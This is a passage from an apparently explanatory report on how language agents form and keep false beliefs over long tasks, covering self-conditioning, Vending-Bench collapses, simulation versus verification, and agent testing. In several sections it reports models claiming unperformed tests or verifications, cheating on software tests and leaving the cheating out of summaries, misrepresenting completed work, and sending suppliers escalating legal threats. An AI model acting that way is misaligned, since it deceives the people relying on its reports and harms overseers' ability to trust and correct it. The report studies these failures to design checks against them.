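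To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest update, so carrying forward an earlier error didn't lower the score. For example, if the model's last answer was 40 when the correct total was 45, and the next word is worth 10, then 50 counts as correct.

Models were less accurate at turn 100 when more of the answers in the history were wrong, an effect called self-conditioning. With an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 improved with model size, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Those models still did worse when the history contained errors, so scale alone solved the problem of handling long text but not self-conditioning.

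Thinking removed the effect in this task. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were about equally accurate whatever the error rate in their earlier answers, even when all of them were wrong. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may have made the models aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation, or that deleting the reasoning from earlier turns may have helped. They also found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers when reasoning. The words and the dictionary were still in the context, so a model could recalculate the total. The agent with the customer records could not do the same from its summary, because the log was gone.

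The running-sum task is artificial, and the evidence from realistic tasks is much weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates, because an agent that repeats a bad search may just have a bad plan.

Later studies support parts of the result. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that altering the correctness of a model's earlier answers changed its later accuracy, and that length was separately harmful. Errors across the whole earlier text had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten items. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to spot and fix mistakes inserted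 into their reasoning. Even when a model caught its own error, it often repeated it.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested how long a single false value survives. He had Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, process a long series of records and write a running count beside each. Without intervention, the model made no counting error in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one count in the model's history to 10 more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number, and its count was still 10 too high when he checked 16 to 20 steps later.

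The model in this experiment kept adding 1 correctly, so under Sinha and colleagues' scoring it would have made no new mistakes. A false record can thus lead an agent to wrong conclusions even when the agent reasons correctly, and it can also make the agent's reasoning less reliable.

Serval also tried correcting the count. When he reminded the model of the true number before every message, the count was right again within one or two steps. In a harder version, with irrelevant text before each message, he gave a single reminder after the first mistake. Of 15 runs, 5 never returned to the true count, 4 recovered and stayed correct to the end, and 4 recovered and later went wrong again. A model can follow a long record even after an accurate observation contradicts it. But Qwen3-8B is a small model from 2025, and Serval notes that thinking might change the results, so the strongest models of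 late 2026 may behave differently.

### What 99% accuracy per step implies

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. At 99% accuracy and 100 steps this is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, half of all runs are still free of mistakes after ln 0.5/ln p steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A small gain in accuracy therefore greatly lengthens the tasks an agent can complete when its accuracy is already close to 100%.

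The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant. Using it to predict success also requires assuming that the agent never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues make both assumptions only for illustration, since their experiments contradict the first.

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, with a 1% chance of error at each step until its first mistake and a 10% chance afterwards. Its chance of a perfect run is still 37%, because the error rate rises only after a mistake. But runs with mistakes now contain 6.8 on average, compared with 1.6 if the rate had stayed at 1%. Average accuracy over all runs drops to about 95.7%, and anyone who assumed that accuracy at every step would expect only about 1% of runs to be perfect. Because the first mistake makes later ones more likely, some runs go well and others go very badly, which average accuracy doesn't show.

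Recovery matters even more in long runs. Suppose that an agent with a correct picture of its situation acquires a false one with probability 1% at each step, and corrects a false one with some fixed probability at each step. Its chance of having the right picture at the end is then:

| Chance of correction per step | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 9% |
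| 20% | 95% | 95% |

Over 1,000 steps, an agent that regularly finds and corrects its mistakes does far better than one that makes a tenth as many but never corrects any, which has a 37% chance of finishing without an error. This holds only if the mistakes are reversible. If an agent deletes customer records because of an error in its notes, finding the error later doesn't restore the records.

Agents now attempt tasks long enough for this to matter. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on its newer tasks, meaning that they succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. (The agent itself may take a very different amount of time.) If such a task took an agent 1,000 steps and any mistake caused failure, a 50% success rate would require 99.93% accuracy per step. More plausibly, agents make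 more mistakes than this and correct many of them. Time-horizon estimates depend on what counts as success. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR's estimate for that model ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated.

### The delivery that had not arrived

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) provides the best-known examples of runs that collapse after one false belief. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It had to order goods by email, have an assistant stock the machine, set prices and collect the money. A run could last up to 2,000 messages, and each model had five runs.

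The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that went off course.

The usual cause was a prediction that the agent recorded as an event. A supplier would confirm an order with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told its assistant to stock them, although they might come later that day. The assistant replied that the goods were not there. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agent instead looked for explanations that fitted its belief. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided the business had failed, declared it closed and, when the daily fee continued, tried to report a financial crime to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once before the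 goods came and then sent the supplier increasingly extreme legal threats.

o3-mini increased its wealth in four of its five runs. In its worst run, it typed out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and kept doing so for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended. A constant, independent error rate would not produce both results. Agents rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did. It gave up, then noticed hundreds of messages later that an email about the delivery was dated after its attempt to stock the machine, and started selling again.

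Backlund and Petersson rule out a growing context as the only explanation for the agents' failures. The agents kept the latest 30,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached that limit after 51 days on average and stopped making sales after 102, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped after 25 days and would have needed 111 to fill its context. Across nine models, the correlation between when the context filled and when sales stopped was only 0.167. Length may still have contributed, since GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

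The models in that study are now old, and more recent ones seem to collapse less readily. In Shi, Li and colleagues' *AutoVend* (2026), five newer models each ran 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, three times. All 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat a simple rule-based program. The simulation also differs too much from Vending-Bench for a direct comparison. For instance, AutoVend's agents received a report on every machine each morning, which may have prevented some false beliefs from lasting.

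Smaller versions of the fault remained. An agent running on Kimi K3 saw that the warehouse held 4,701 items in total and planned as if these included the products it wanted. The system rejected all 49 of its restocking instructions. GLM-5.3-Flash had four instructions rejected because only three units of a product were left. It corrected the plan, then issued the same four impossible instructions five days later. The rejection changed its next actions but evidently not the plan it later went back to. Shi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and did not measure how common such cases are.

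In *MerchantBench*, another simulation, agents ran an online shop for a simulated year. The best agent ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets.

### Unperformed work in developers' reports

Developers have documented the same fault in their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes one case in which the model said it had tested its work end to end when it had not, and another in which it concluded that it had found a security problem from a test it never ran. Anthropic also had Claude screen 886 everyday coding sessions with a near-final Mythos 5. The most frequent fault, with 41 cases, was stating an unverified guess as fact. Claude was screening for conspicuous mistakes, so it probably missed less obvious ones. According to Forkast, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes the model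 writing in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not.

Newer Claude models do better on tests of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview beat every other Claude model tested on nearly every honesty measure. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the June model gave dishonest summaries of code in 4.6% of test cases, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

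These figures suggest rapid improvement, but tests designed to provoke a fault do not measure how often it occurs in ordinary work. Even a low rate can make an error likely over a long run. If an agent wrote 50 summaries and each independently had a 4.6% chance of being false, about 90% of runs would contain at least one false summary. MIRAGE-Bench and HalluWorld, described in "Testing an agent before relying on it", test for hallucination more directly.

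### Confusion and misreporting

The agent that reported 12,000 copied records may have overlooked the warning, or it may have read the warning and reported success anyway. The false report is the same either way, but the remedies differ. Showing the log to an agent that overlooked the warning should correct its report, while an agent that already knows what the log contains needs an outside check on what it reports.

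Telling confusion from misreporting requires records of what the tools returned, what the agent wrote while reasoning, and what it told the user. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, similarly compare what agents observe, communicate and execute. If the agent states in both its reasoning and its report that the copy succeeded, and only the log shows otherwise, confusion is more likely. If the agent mentions the full disk in its reasoning but omits it from the report, it is misreporting. Forkast describes such a case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries left out strategies that the model had called cheating in its reasoning.

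An agent's later actions are also evidence of whether it believed its report. The Vending-Bench agents sent their assistant to stock goods that had not arrived, which gained them nothing and makes sense only if they were acting on a false belief. Mistakes are more suspicious if they nearly always make the agent's work look better than if they sometimes make it look worse. A direct test is to show the agent the overlooked output again and ask for a new report. In the ALFWorld cases described in "When an agent's own actions and predictions count as evidence", plainly telling the agents the true situation changed their answers and improved their results, which suggests they had been confused.

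Many cases fall between the two. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek V4 Pro, found that models often misrepresented their work without any sign of a plan to deceive. In its reasoning, the model typically wrote only that it would now summarise what it had done. Across many models, those that cheated more on tasks also tended to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as ones about software that doesn't exist. A general habit of producing plausible text could explain both, although the study also discusses other common causes, such as the developer's priorities. Reasoning that contains no plan to deceive is weak evidence of honesty, because a model can write "all tests passed" as the most likely ending to a report without having formed any view of whether they did.

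## Deciding when a language agent should simulate and when it should check

Before the agent with the 12,000 customer records deletes the originals, it can simulate the deletion by predicting what will be left afterwards, or check the new server by counting the records there. Only the check guards against a mistake here, because a simulation that starts from the false note "12,000 records copied" will predict that nothing is lost. Simulation is useful when the agent knows its situation and has to choose between actions but can't try each one out. Simulating and checking both take time and tokens, and simulation doesn't always improve the choice.

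### Agents that decide for themselves when to simulate

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models an optional simulator. At each step, the agent could try an action in the simulator or carry it out for real. Four of the tasks required acting: crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, pushing boxes in Sokoban, finding a place in a building, and moving objects with a robot arm. In these tasks the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right. The other tasks were questions about pictures, for which a video model supplied the predictions.

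Even with a perfect simulator, six of the nine models did worse on average in the acting tasks than without one. Qian and colleagues report losses of up to 5%, but their detailed results include a larger one, from 35% to 27% for Llama-4-Maverick. GPT-5 gained most in tasks where a wrong move can't be undone. Its success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban.

Some models simulated in fewer than 1% of cases on the picture questions, and GPT-5 never did. But too little simulation can't explain the losses in the acting tasks, because Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in nearly every case there and lost the most. Agents also misused about 15% of the predicted rollouts, either by misreading predictions or by continuing to plan and repeat actions without making progress. Often an agent used the simulator to confirm a single guess. If the guess was wrong, a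 plausible simulation built on it made the agent more confident in its mistake.

Requiring agents to simulate before every action lowered average success in all four acting tasks. Agents that called the simulator more often also succeeded less, though harder tasks may have prompted more calls. Using a better video model changed accuracy on the picture questions by at most one percentage point. Training one small model on 531 successful examples raised its score on the frozen lake task from 45% to 48%, but did not help with a type of question that was not in the training examples.

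GPT-5 was the newest model in the study, so the models of late 2026 may use a simulator better. Still, a designer can't assume that giving an agent accurate predictions will help it.

### Systems that fix the procedure

Simulation has helped in systems where software decides what to simulate and how to use the result. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WebDreamer, in which a language model proposes several actions on a web page and discards the irrelevant ones. The model then describes in a few sentences what each remaining action would change, and scores each predicted outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The software averages several scores for each action, carries out the highest-scoring one and observes the real page before repeating these steps.

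With GPT-4o making the predictions, WebDreamer raised the success rate from 17.6% to 23.6% on one set of web tasks, from 26% to 37% on another and from 20.2% to 25% on a third. The last gain amounts to five more tasks out of 104. Scoring the actions without simulating them helped only a little, so the predictions contributed to the gains. But simulation also increased the average time per task on a site of classified advertisements from 68 seconds to 184.

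In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined where such predictions go wrong. Given a page, an action and two candidates for the next page, three language models picked the right one 77–86% of the time. When the models had to write out a whole procedure, it matched the official tutorial in only 50–65% of cases. Giving them the relevant tutorial raised this to 85–95%. The R-WoM system therefore looks up tutorials before it simulates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 28.5% of a set of desktop tasks without simulation, 31.2% with WebDreamer and 38.5% with R-WoM.

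WebDreamer lost its advantage on tasks without ready-made tutorials, where it lowered the success rates of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 Sonnet by 1.4 percentage points each and raised that of Claude 4.5 Sonnet by only 0.5. R-WoM still raised each model's success rate by about 3.5 points, using tutorials that the researchers had generated from recorded runs.

In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the agent vary how far it looks ahead. They first trained a small language model to predict what happens in each test environment. In the simpler version of their system, the agent chooses how many steps to imagine, simulates them, considers what could go wrong and then picks a real action. With Qwen3-8B, this agent succeeded on 41.4% of the ALFWorld household tasks, compared with 19.3% for an agent that reasons and acts without simulating.

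In the other version, the agent learns by reinforcement when to imagine, and receives a small penalty for every imagined step. It succeeded in 88.6% of the household tasks, compared with 82.1% for the best rival training method. Without reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 71.4%, hardly more than the 70.7% for an agent that only imitated experts. This suggests that the predictions weren't much help until the agent learned how to use them. But reinforcement learning also gave the agent practice at the tasks, and the rival methods relied mainly on imitation, so the gain isn't due to imagination alone.

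### How far the predictions hold

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested longer simulations. They trained small language models on tens of thousands of recorded runs, had agents complete whole tasks inside these world models, and replayed the same actions in the real environment. For one world model, the replayed runs succeeded 96% as often as runs in which the agent acted in the real ALFWorld from the start, and over 90% as often in two other rule-based text environments. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the figure was 67%, mainly because the model could not predict search results.

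| System | What makes the predictions | How far ahead simulation works |
|---|---|---|
| WebDreamer | General language model | Best at 1 step in the original tests; gets worse beyond 2 in Mei and colleagues' tests |
| R-WoM | General language model with tutorials | Best at about 3 steps |
| Imagine-then-Plan | Language model trained on the environment | Best at 3 steps in ALFWorld |
| *From Word to World* | Language model trained on the environment | Whole tasks in rule-based environments, but not in WebShop |

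When WebDreamer simulates more than one step ahead, the language model has to propose an action on a page that it has only predicted. Gu and colleagues found that it tends to propose whatever would advance the task, such as clicking a "buy" button that the predicted page doesn't have. Every simulated path then looks fairly promising, so the scores no longer separate good first actions from bad ones.

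The last two rows appear to conflict, since both systems used ALFWorld. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues gave their world model a full description of the household at the start, including things the agent couldn't see. A model that doesn't know what is in a closed drawer can't predict what the agent will find there, however well it knows the rules. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) makes the same point about real software, where the full state may be too large to fit in a prompt and a fixed selection may leave out what matters. The two studies also measured different things, and a plan can succeed even if many details of the predicted rooms are wrong.

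For a language agent on the web, simulating one step ahead is a sensible start. Two or three steps are worth trying if the agent has good documentation or a predictor trained on its environment. Simulating further ahead needs supporting evidence from that environment.

### Why good agents gain less

Simulation helps when it turns wrong choices into right ones more often than the reverse. Suppose that it corrects half of an agent's wrong choices and spoils a tenth of its right ones. An agent that would have chosen correctly 70% of the time improves to

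0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%,

while one that would have been right 95% of the time drops to 88%. The two effects cancel at about 83%. A stronger agent may also make better use of simulation, so this is only a rough guide, but it fits the small gains with newer Claude models.

The same calculation may help explain why WebDreamer did better than Qian and colleagues' agents. WebDreamer's software compares several actions and then acts, so the agent has little chance to get stuck in a loop or seek confirmation of one guess. Qian and colleagues' agents, even when forced to simulate, still decided what to simulate and how to interpret the results. Qian and colleagues recommend a similar comparison of several hypotheses. Nobody has run the same models through both procedures on the same tasks, so this explanation remains untested.

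### A second model that can disagree

An agent that predicts a result and then judges its own prediction is likely to repeat its mistake. Song and Cai's Hybrid-WM gets a second opinion from a small network trained on real transitions. It represents a task as a set of linked items, each with a status such as pending, completed or failed, and works as follows:

1. For each available action, the network predicts which items will change, whether the action is valid, how risky it is and how much it will help.
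2. The language model sees these predictions for the most valuable and the riskiest actions. It chooses an action and writes down the state it expects.
3. The software compares the set A of items that the language model expects to change with the set B that the network expects to change. Their agreement is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.
4. If agreement is high, the action stands. If it is moderate, the software raises the action's estimated risk. If it is low, the language model sees the discrepancy and revises its action or its prediction.
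5. If the action still looks too risky, the software offers safer ones. The agent then acts and observes the real result.

Suppose the customer-records task has the items "copy", "verify" and "delete". The agent runs the copy command and predicts that "copy" and "verify" will change, while the network predicts that only "copy" will. Their agreement is 1/2, which may be low enough to make the agent notice that it hasn't verified anything yet.

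However, the formula compares only which items change, not what they change to. If the agent predicts that the copy will be completed and the network predicts that it will fail, both predict a change to "copy", so agreement is a perfect 1. The risk estimate might still trigger a warning, but a designer who borrows the idea should also compare the predicted statuses.

In the main comparison, Hybrid-WM succeeded in 83.8% of tasks, compared with 66.8% for an agent that only replans after each observation. Song and Cai used a behavioural simulator to make the decisions instead of a language model. This program imitates how often a language model picks certain actions, predicts false states and accepts corrections. They calibrated it on five real runs of GPT-4o-mini in one of the four test environments and scaled the settings for the other three. The 17-point gain therefore depends partly on assumptions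 about how a language model responds to correction.

In live runs with GPT-4o-mini in the same four environments, both agents completed every task, so Hybrid-WM could not improve the success rate. It reduced the share of predicted statuses that were false from 17.6% to 3.5% and used about 20% more tokens. In a live test on a different task, following links through a database of facts, it raised the success rate from 83.3% to 87.2% but used 75% more tokens, and about 80% of the predicted statuses were still false.

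Song and Cai also give a formula for the fraction of errors that remain after correction. If the comparison detects a false prediction with probability α, and the agent then repairs it with probability β, that fraction is 1 − αβ. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.7, it is 44%. The formula assumes that the agent never abandons a correct prediction when the network disagrees with it. Correction also requires a second model whose mistakes differ from the language model's, since α is close to zero if they make the same ones.

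### Label predictions as predictions

Each note the agent writes should state whether its content is expected or observed, and an observed fact should include the time and the command that produced it. Before the copy, the note would read "expected: 12,000 records on the new server; observed: nothing yet". The software should fill in the observed half from the tool's output, because a model that can invent a result can also label it "observed". Storing these fields outside the conversation keeps them intact when the model condenses its history.

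This rule is based only on argument. Qian and colleagues advise treating simulations as uncertain hypotheses, but they did not test labeling them. Their set-up puts simulated and real results into the same history, which labels should make safer.

### Read the state back after each change

A command may finish without an error but fail to do what the agent wanted, or it may work and return nothing. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which can change a computer's state without producing informative output. After each change, the agent should therefore run a separate command to check the result, such as one that counts the records on the new server. This command has to read the system itself, not the agent's own notes.

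The evidence for this rule is good but indirect. In WebShop, GPT-4o's simulated runs transferred to the real shop only 56% as well as they should have. When Li and colleagues started each simulation from real search results, the figure rose to nearly 100%, so one well-placed real observation removed most of the drift. The ALFWorld routine, in which an agent compares what it expected with what it sees, also produced gains that support the rule, though it changed several things at once.

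A checker is harder to mislead if it hasn't seen the agent's account of its work. In *StateAct* (2026), a separate checker starts when the agent declares a task finished. It receives the original instruction and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping. It has to find the file or database named in the task by itself, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. If something is missing, the agent gets up to three rounds to fix it. Such a checker would count the copied records without seeing the figure of 12,000 in the note. But it would have to run before the deletion, because the originals would be gone by the end of the task.

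### Let unverified notes expire

The agent should stop treating an unconfirmed note as a fact after a set number of steps. The software can turn the note into a question, so that "12,000 records copied" becomes "were all 12,000 records copied?" Deleting the note could lead the agent to repeat the work.

Observed facts go out of date as well. If a fact has a 1% chance of changing at each step, the agent can be 95% sure of it for only about five steps. At 0.1%, it can be that sure for about 51 steps. The agent should therefore set a much shorter time limit on a stock level than on a supplier's address. This rule, too, is supported only by argument, and if the limit is too short, the agent spends its time rechecking facts that haven't changed.

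### Check before irreversible steps

Here the evidence is more direct. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and the agent can't take it back. Li and colleagues had agents simulate each purchase and go ahead only if the world model predicted success. Success rates changed as follows:

| Agent | No simulation | Up to 2 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
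| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

More attempts did not always help. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated simulation changes the agent's context and moves it into situations the world model hasn't learned. Selection may also contribute. If the model wrongly approves a bad purchase 20% of the time, an agent that proposes ten bad purchases in a row has an 89% chance of getting at least one approved.

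Simulation can't reveal that the agent is wrong about the present, so before an irreversible step the agent also needs to check the actual state of whatever that step depends on. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) compares agents that verify stored memories before using them. When the agent verified everything, the rate of harmful actions at the checking stage was 24%, against 64% with a method that checked sparingly, but verifying everything cost sixteen times as much. Part of the added safety came from acting less often, in 63% of cases instead of 97%. The agents that verified everything still completed more tasks, 75% against 68%.

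Some checks take very little work. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) proposes testing whether the installed version of a tool supports a command, and refusing to run it if it isn't supported. This catches malformed commands, but not a valid command that would delete the wrong records.

Where possible, the designer should make the step reversible, for example by having the agent archive the original records for a month instead of deleting them. None of the benchmarks compared in the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) gives an agent credit for keeping a way to undo its action. They count a payment or deletion as correct if it satisfies the task, even if the information it was based on later proves out of date.

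### Restart from observed state when the record is contaminated

If a check contradicts a note, correcting that note may not be enough, because the agent may have based later notes on it and the old text can keep influencing what the model writes. It is safer to start a new context with the original instruction, a fresh reading of the state, and a list of completed actions from the software's log. Without that list, the restarted agent might pay an invoice twice. The new context should not include the old summary, which may contain the same error in another form.

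The experiments that support restarting tested the effects of a model's history, not restarts themselves. Errors in that history can lead to new ones (self-conditioning), and a single reminder of the truth doesn't always override a false record. A clean context removes those errors, but also whatever the agent had learned and not yet written to the log, so restarting after every minor discrepancy would waste a lot of work.

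### How often to check

Routine checks limit how long a false belief can last. Suppose that each step has a 2% chance of introducing one, and that it stays until the next check. The chance of still having a correct picture j steps after a check is 0.98ʲ. An agent that checks every K steps therefore holds a false belief for an average share of

1 − (0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98ᴷ)/K

of its steps. The third column of this table gives the result if every check works. The last two columns assume that the agent misreads some checks and so keeps its false belief until a later one:

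| Steps between checks | Checks per 1,000 steps | No false belief missed | 1 in 5 missed | Half missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 14% | 24% |
| 50 | 20 | 38% | 46% | 62% |

If a check takes as long as an ordinary step, checking after every step doubles the length of the run, while checking every ten steps adds a tenth. The best interval depends on how much harm a false belief does. If taking one step on a false belief is as harmful as the delay from one check, the square-root rule from "Choosing how often to observe again while acting" gives an interval of about ten steps. If it is a hundred times as harmful, the agent should check after every step.

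Frequent checks also make up for unreliable ones, as long as the misreadings are independent. An agent that checks every step but misses a false belief half the time is wrong far less often than one that checks only every ten steps but reads every check correctly. Independence is an optimistic assumption for a language model, though, because an agent that has explained away one warning about a full disk may explain away the next in the same way, and then more checks don't help. Using a different method for some checks, or a checker with a fresh context, makes repeated misreading less likely.

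A check can also mislead an agent that was right. If 1% of checks overturn a correct belief, an agent that checks every step holds a false belief for about 3% of its steps, instead of the 2% it would if checks never did this. The harm is small here, but it grows if the agent acts on a false alarm, for example by copying all the records again over newer versions.

An agent should check just before any irreversible step, however often it checks routinely. With a check every ten steps, an agent is wrong 10% of the time on average, but 18% of the time by the tenth step after a check. If it deletes records on that step and waits for the scheduled check, it will discover any mistake only after the records are gone.

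## Testing an agent before relying on it

Every choice about horizons, penalties and checks assumes something about where an agent's predictions go wrong, and that assumption may not hold for a particular agent. The tests below begin by checking the agent's predictions and end by checking how it reacts when one proves false. The early tests suit agents with a separate world model but can be adapted to language agents. The test that introduces a fault into the environment works with any agent.

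### Compare promised and real returns during training

Developers can save the policy at regular points in training, run each saved version in the model and in the real environment from the same starting states, and plot the two returns together. A gap that stays the same size may be harmless, because the model can still rank the policies correctly. A widening gap suggests that the policy is exploiting the model's errors, as in Kieto's battle game. The gap did not widen for MBPO's hopping robot or Dream-MPC's pendulum.

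It also helps to count how many pairs of saved versions the model ranks in the wrong order (five versions give ten pairs), since Bhamidipaty and colleagues define exploitation this way.

Chance can hide a widening gap or make one appear where there is none. If a policy truly succeeds half the time, its measured success rate will typically be off by about 11 percentage points after 20 real episodes and by 5 after 100. The comparison also can't reveal a good policy if the model's predictions for it are too low.

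One test for a language agent is to compare how often it reports success with how often an independent check confirms it. If the agent reports 95 successes in 100 tasks and the check confirms 80, it overstates its success rate by 15 percentage points. The test should be repeated after each round of training or change to the agent's instructions.

### Replay recorded actions in the model

The next test is to feed the model the actions from a real run and plot its error at each step, as in "Choosing how far ahead to imagine". The plot should show the worst rollouts as well as the average, because an average error of 2 centimetres could mean 1 centimetre in 99 rollouts and more than a metre in the hundredth. It should also show the error of a predictor that assumes nothing changes, which any useful model should beat. Another test is to replay each sequence with actions from a different recording.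 If the error barely rises, the model's predictions barely depend on the actions. The recordings should include some of the planner at work, because a good result applies only to the kinds of behaviour recorded.

A tester can adapt the test to a language agent by stopping a recorded run just before a command, having the agent write down the output it expects, and comparing that with the recorded output. Asking the agent to predict the state five or twenty commands later lets the tester plot error against the number of steps ahead.

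### Vary the replanning interval

A tester can run the same agent from the same starting states, replanning every 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. If performance holds up to 8 steps and collapses at 16, the predictions become too inaccurate to plan with somewhere between those two intervals. That range also indicates how long the agent could continue if a sensor failed. If performance is worse at short intervals, the agent probably lacks memory or scores plans only at their end, and a better world model would fix neither problem.

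A flat curve, where longer intervals between checks do no harm, may mean that the model is accurate or that nothing happens that the agent needs to see. Repeating the test with a disturbance, such as somebody closing a door while the agent is carrying out a plan, can help distinguish the two. If long intervals still do no harm, the disturbance was probably too mild to test anything.

For a language agent, the software can hold back tool outputs until the agent has issued 1, 5 or 20 commands. The rest of the history should stay the same, because an evaluator who changed both the interval and the history couldn't tell which had caused a drop in success. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave language models the same operations with either a full or a shortened history, and success fell faster with the shortened one.

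### Make the environment contradict the agent

For the agent that copies 12,000 customer records, the evaluator could alter the copy command so that it stops after 8,400 and still prints "finished". A count on the new server must return the true number, because the test is fair only if the agent can discover the fault. The evaluator then records whether the agent notices, how many steps it takes to correct itself, and whether "12,000 records copied" remains in its notes. The results must include runs in which the agent never corrects itself. If six agents recover after three steps and four never do, reporting only an average of three steps omits the four most important failures.

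*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) provides a template for such a test. Kraishan ran six language models through 24 multi-step tasks, 1,920 trials in all, and planted a single fault in most trials. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout or a missing tool, and others made the tool return a plausible but wrong value. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of comparable trials with no fault, so a test without fault-free runs would overstate how well agents detect faults.

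Fault-free runs are also a useful baseline for measuring recovery. Two such runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a wrong value, the rate was 60.4%, so the fault hardly changed what the agents did to the environment. It could still make their reports false, so an evaluator should check the report as well as the final state.

Kraishan tried adding an instruction to check every result in only one pair of models, and it made no difference. Models that reasoned before acting noticed fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often and recovered about equally well. These were fairly small or old models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Kraishan judged noticing from what the agents wrote, so an agent that changed its approach without mentioning the fault counted as having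 missed it.

His silent fault is the reverse of the one in the customer-records test. The action worked but the tool returned a wrong value, while the altered copy command fails and reports success. An agent could handle one fault and miss the other, so testing with both is worthwhile.

Real services produce silent faults without any help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, searched a commercial database for people with the job level "vp" and got 28,417 results. The same search with "vice_president" returned zero and no error. When twelve language models met such failures, they detected 12% of them and repaired none, and in 41% of cases they told the user that nothing existed. Listing the accepted terms in the tool's formal description eliminated the wrong terms in tests, so some failures of this kind are better fixed in the tool than in the agent. (Some of the researchers work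 for the company whose service they used to reach these databases.)

### Follow the false claim through the notes

A false claim can disappear from an agent's notes without the agent ever correcting it. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) follows two errors through one run of a small model that rewrote its notes after every step. According to the notes, the agent was in the bathroom and a metal pot held an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty, but it corrected only the location. Later the wrong location came back, and the claim about the pot became vague and then disappeared.

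Choi and colleagues therefore distinguish errors that persist, errors that return after a correction, and errors that the agent drops without correcting. They chose this run afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common each outcome is. An evaluator should also count the true statements that remain in the agent's notes, since an agent could remove every error by deleting all its notes.

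One way to test whether a note does harm is to delete it and run the task again. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined an agent that writes itself a lesson after each failed attempt. In 16 of 50 household tasks, at least half of the later lessons nearly repeated earlier ones, and none of the 121 lessons in those tasks named the object the agent was supposed to find. With its memory wiped, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt, though they had taken seven and eight attempts with the memory. It still failed the other 14, so in most cases the false lessons were not the only obstacle. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, but the same test works with any agent that keeps notes.

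An evaluator can find out when a false belief forms by questioning the agent before and after an action, as Wang and colleagues did in ALFWorld. Asking on a copy of the run is best, because the question may prompt the agent to check its belief.

### What the benchmarks have found

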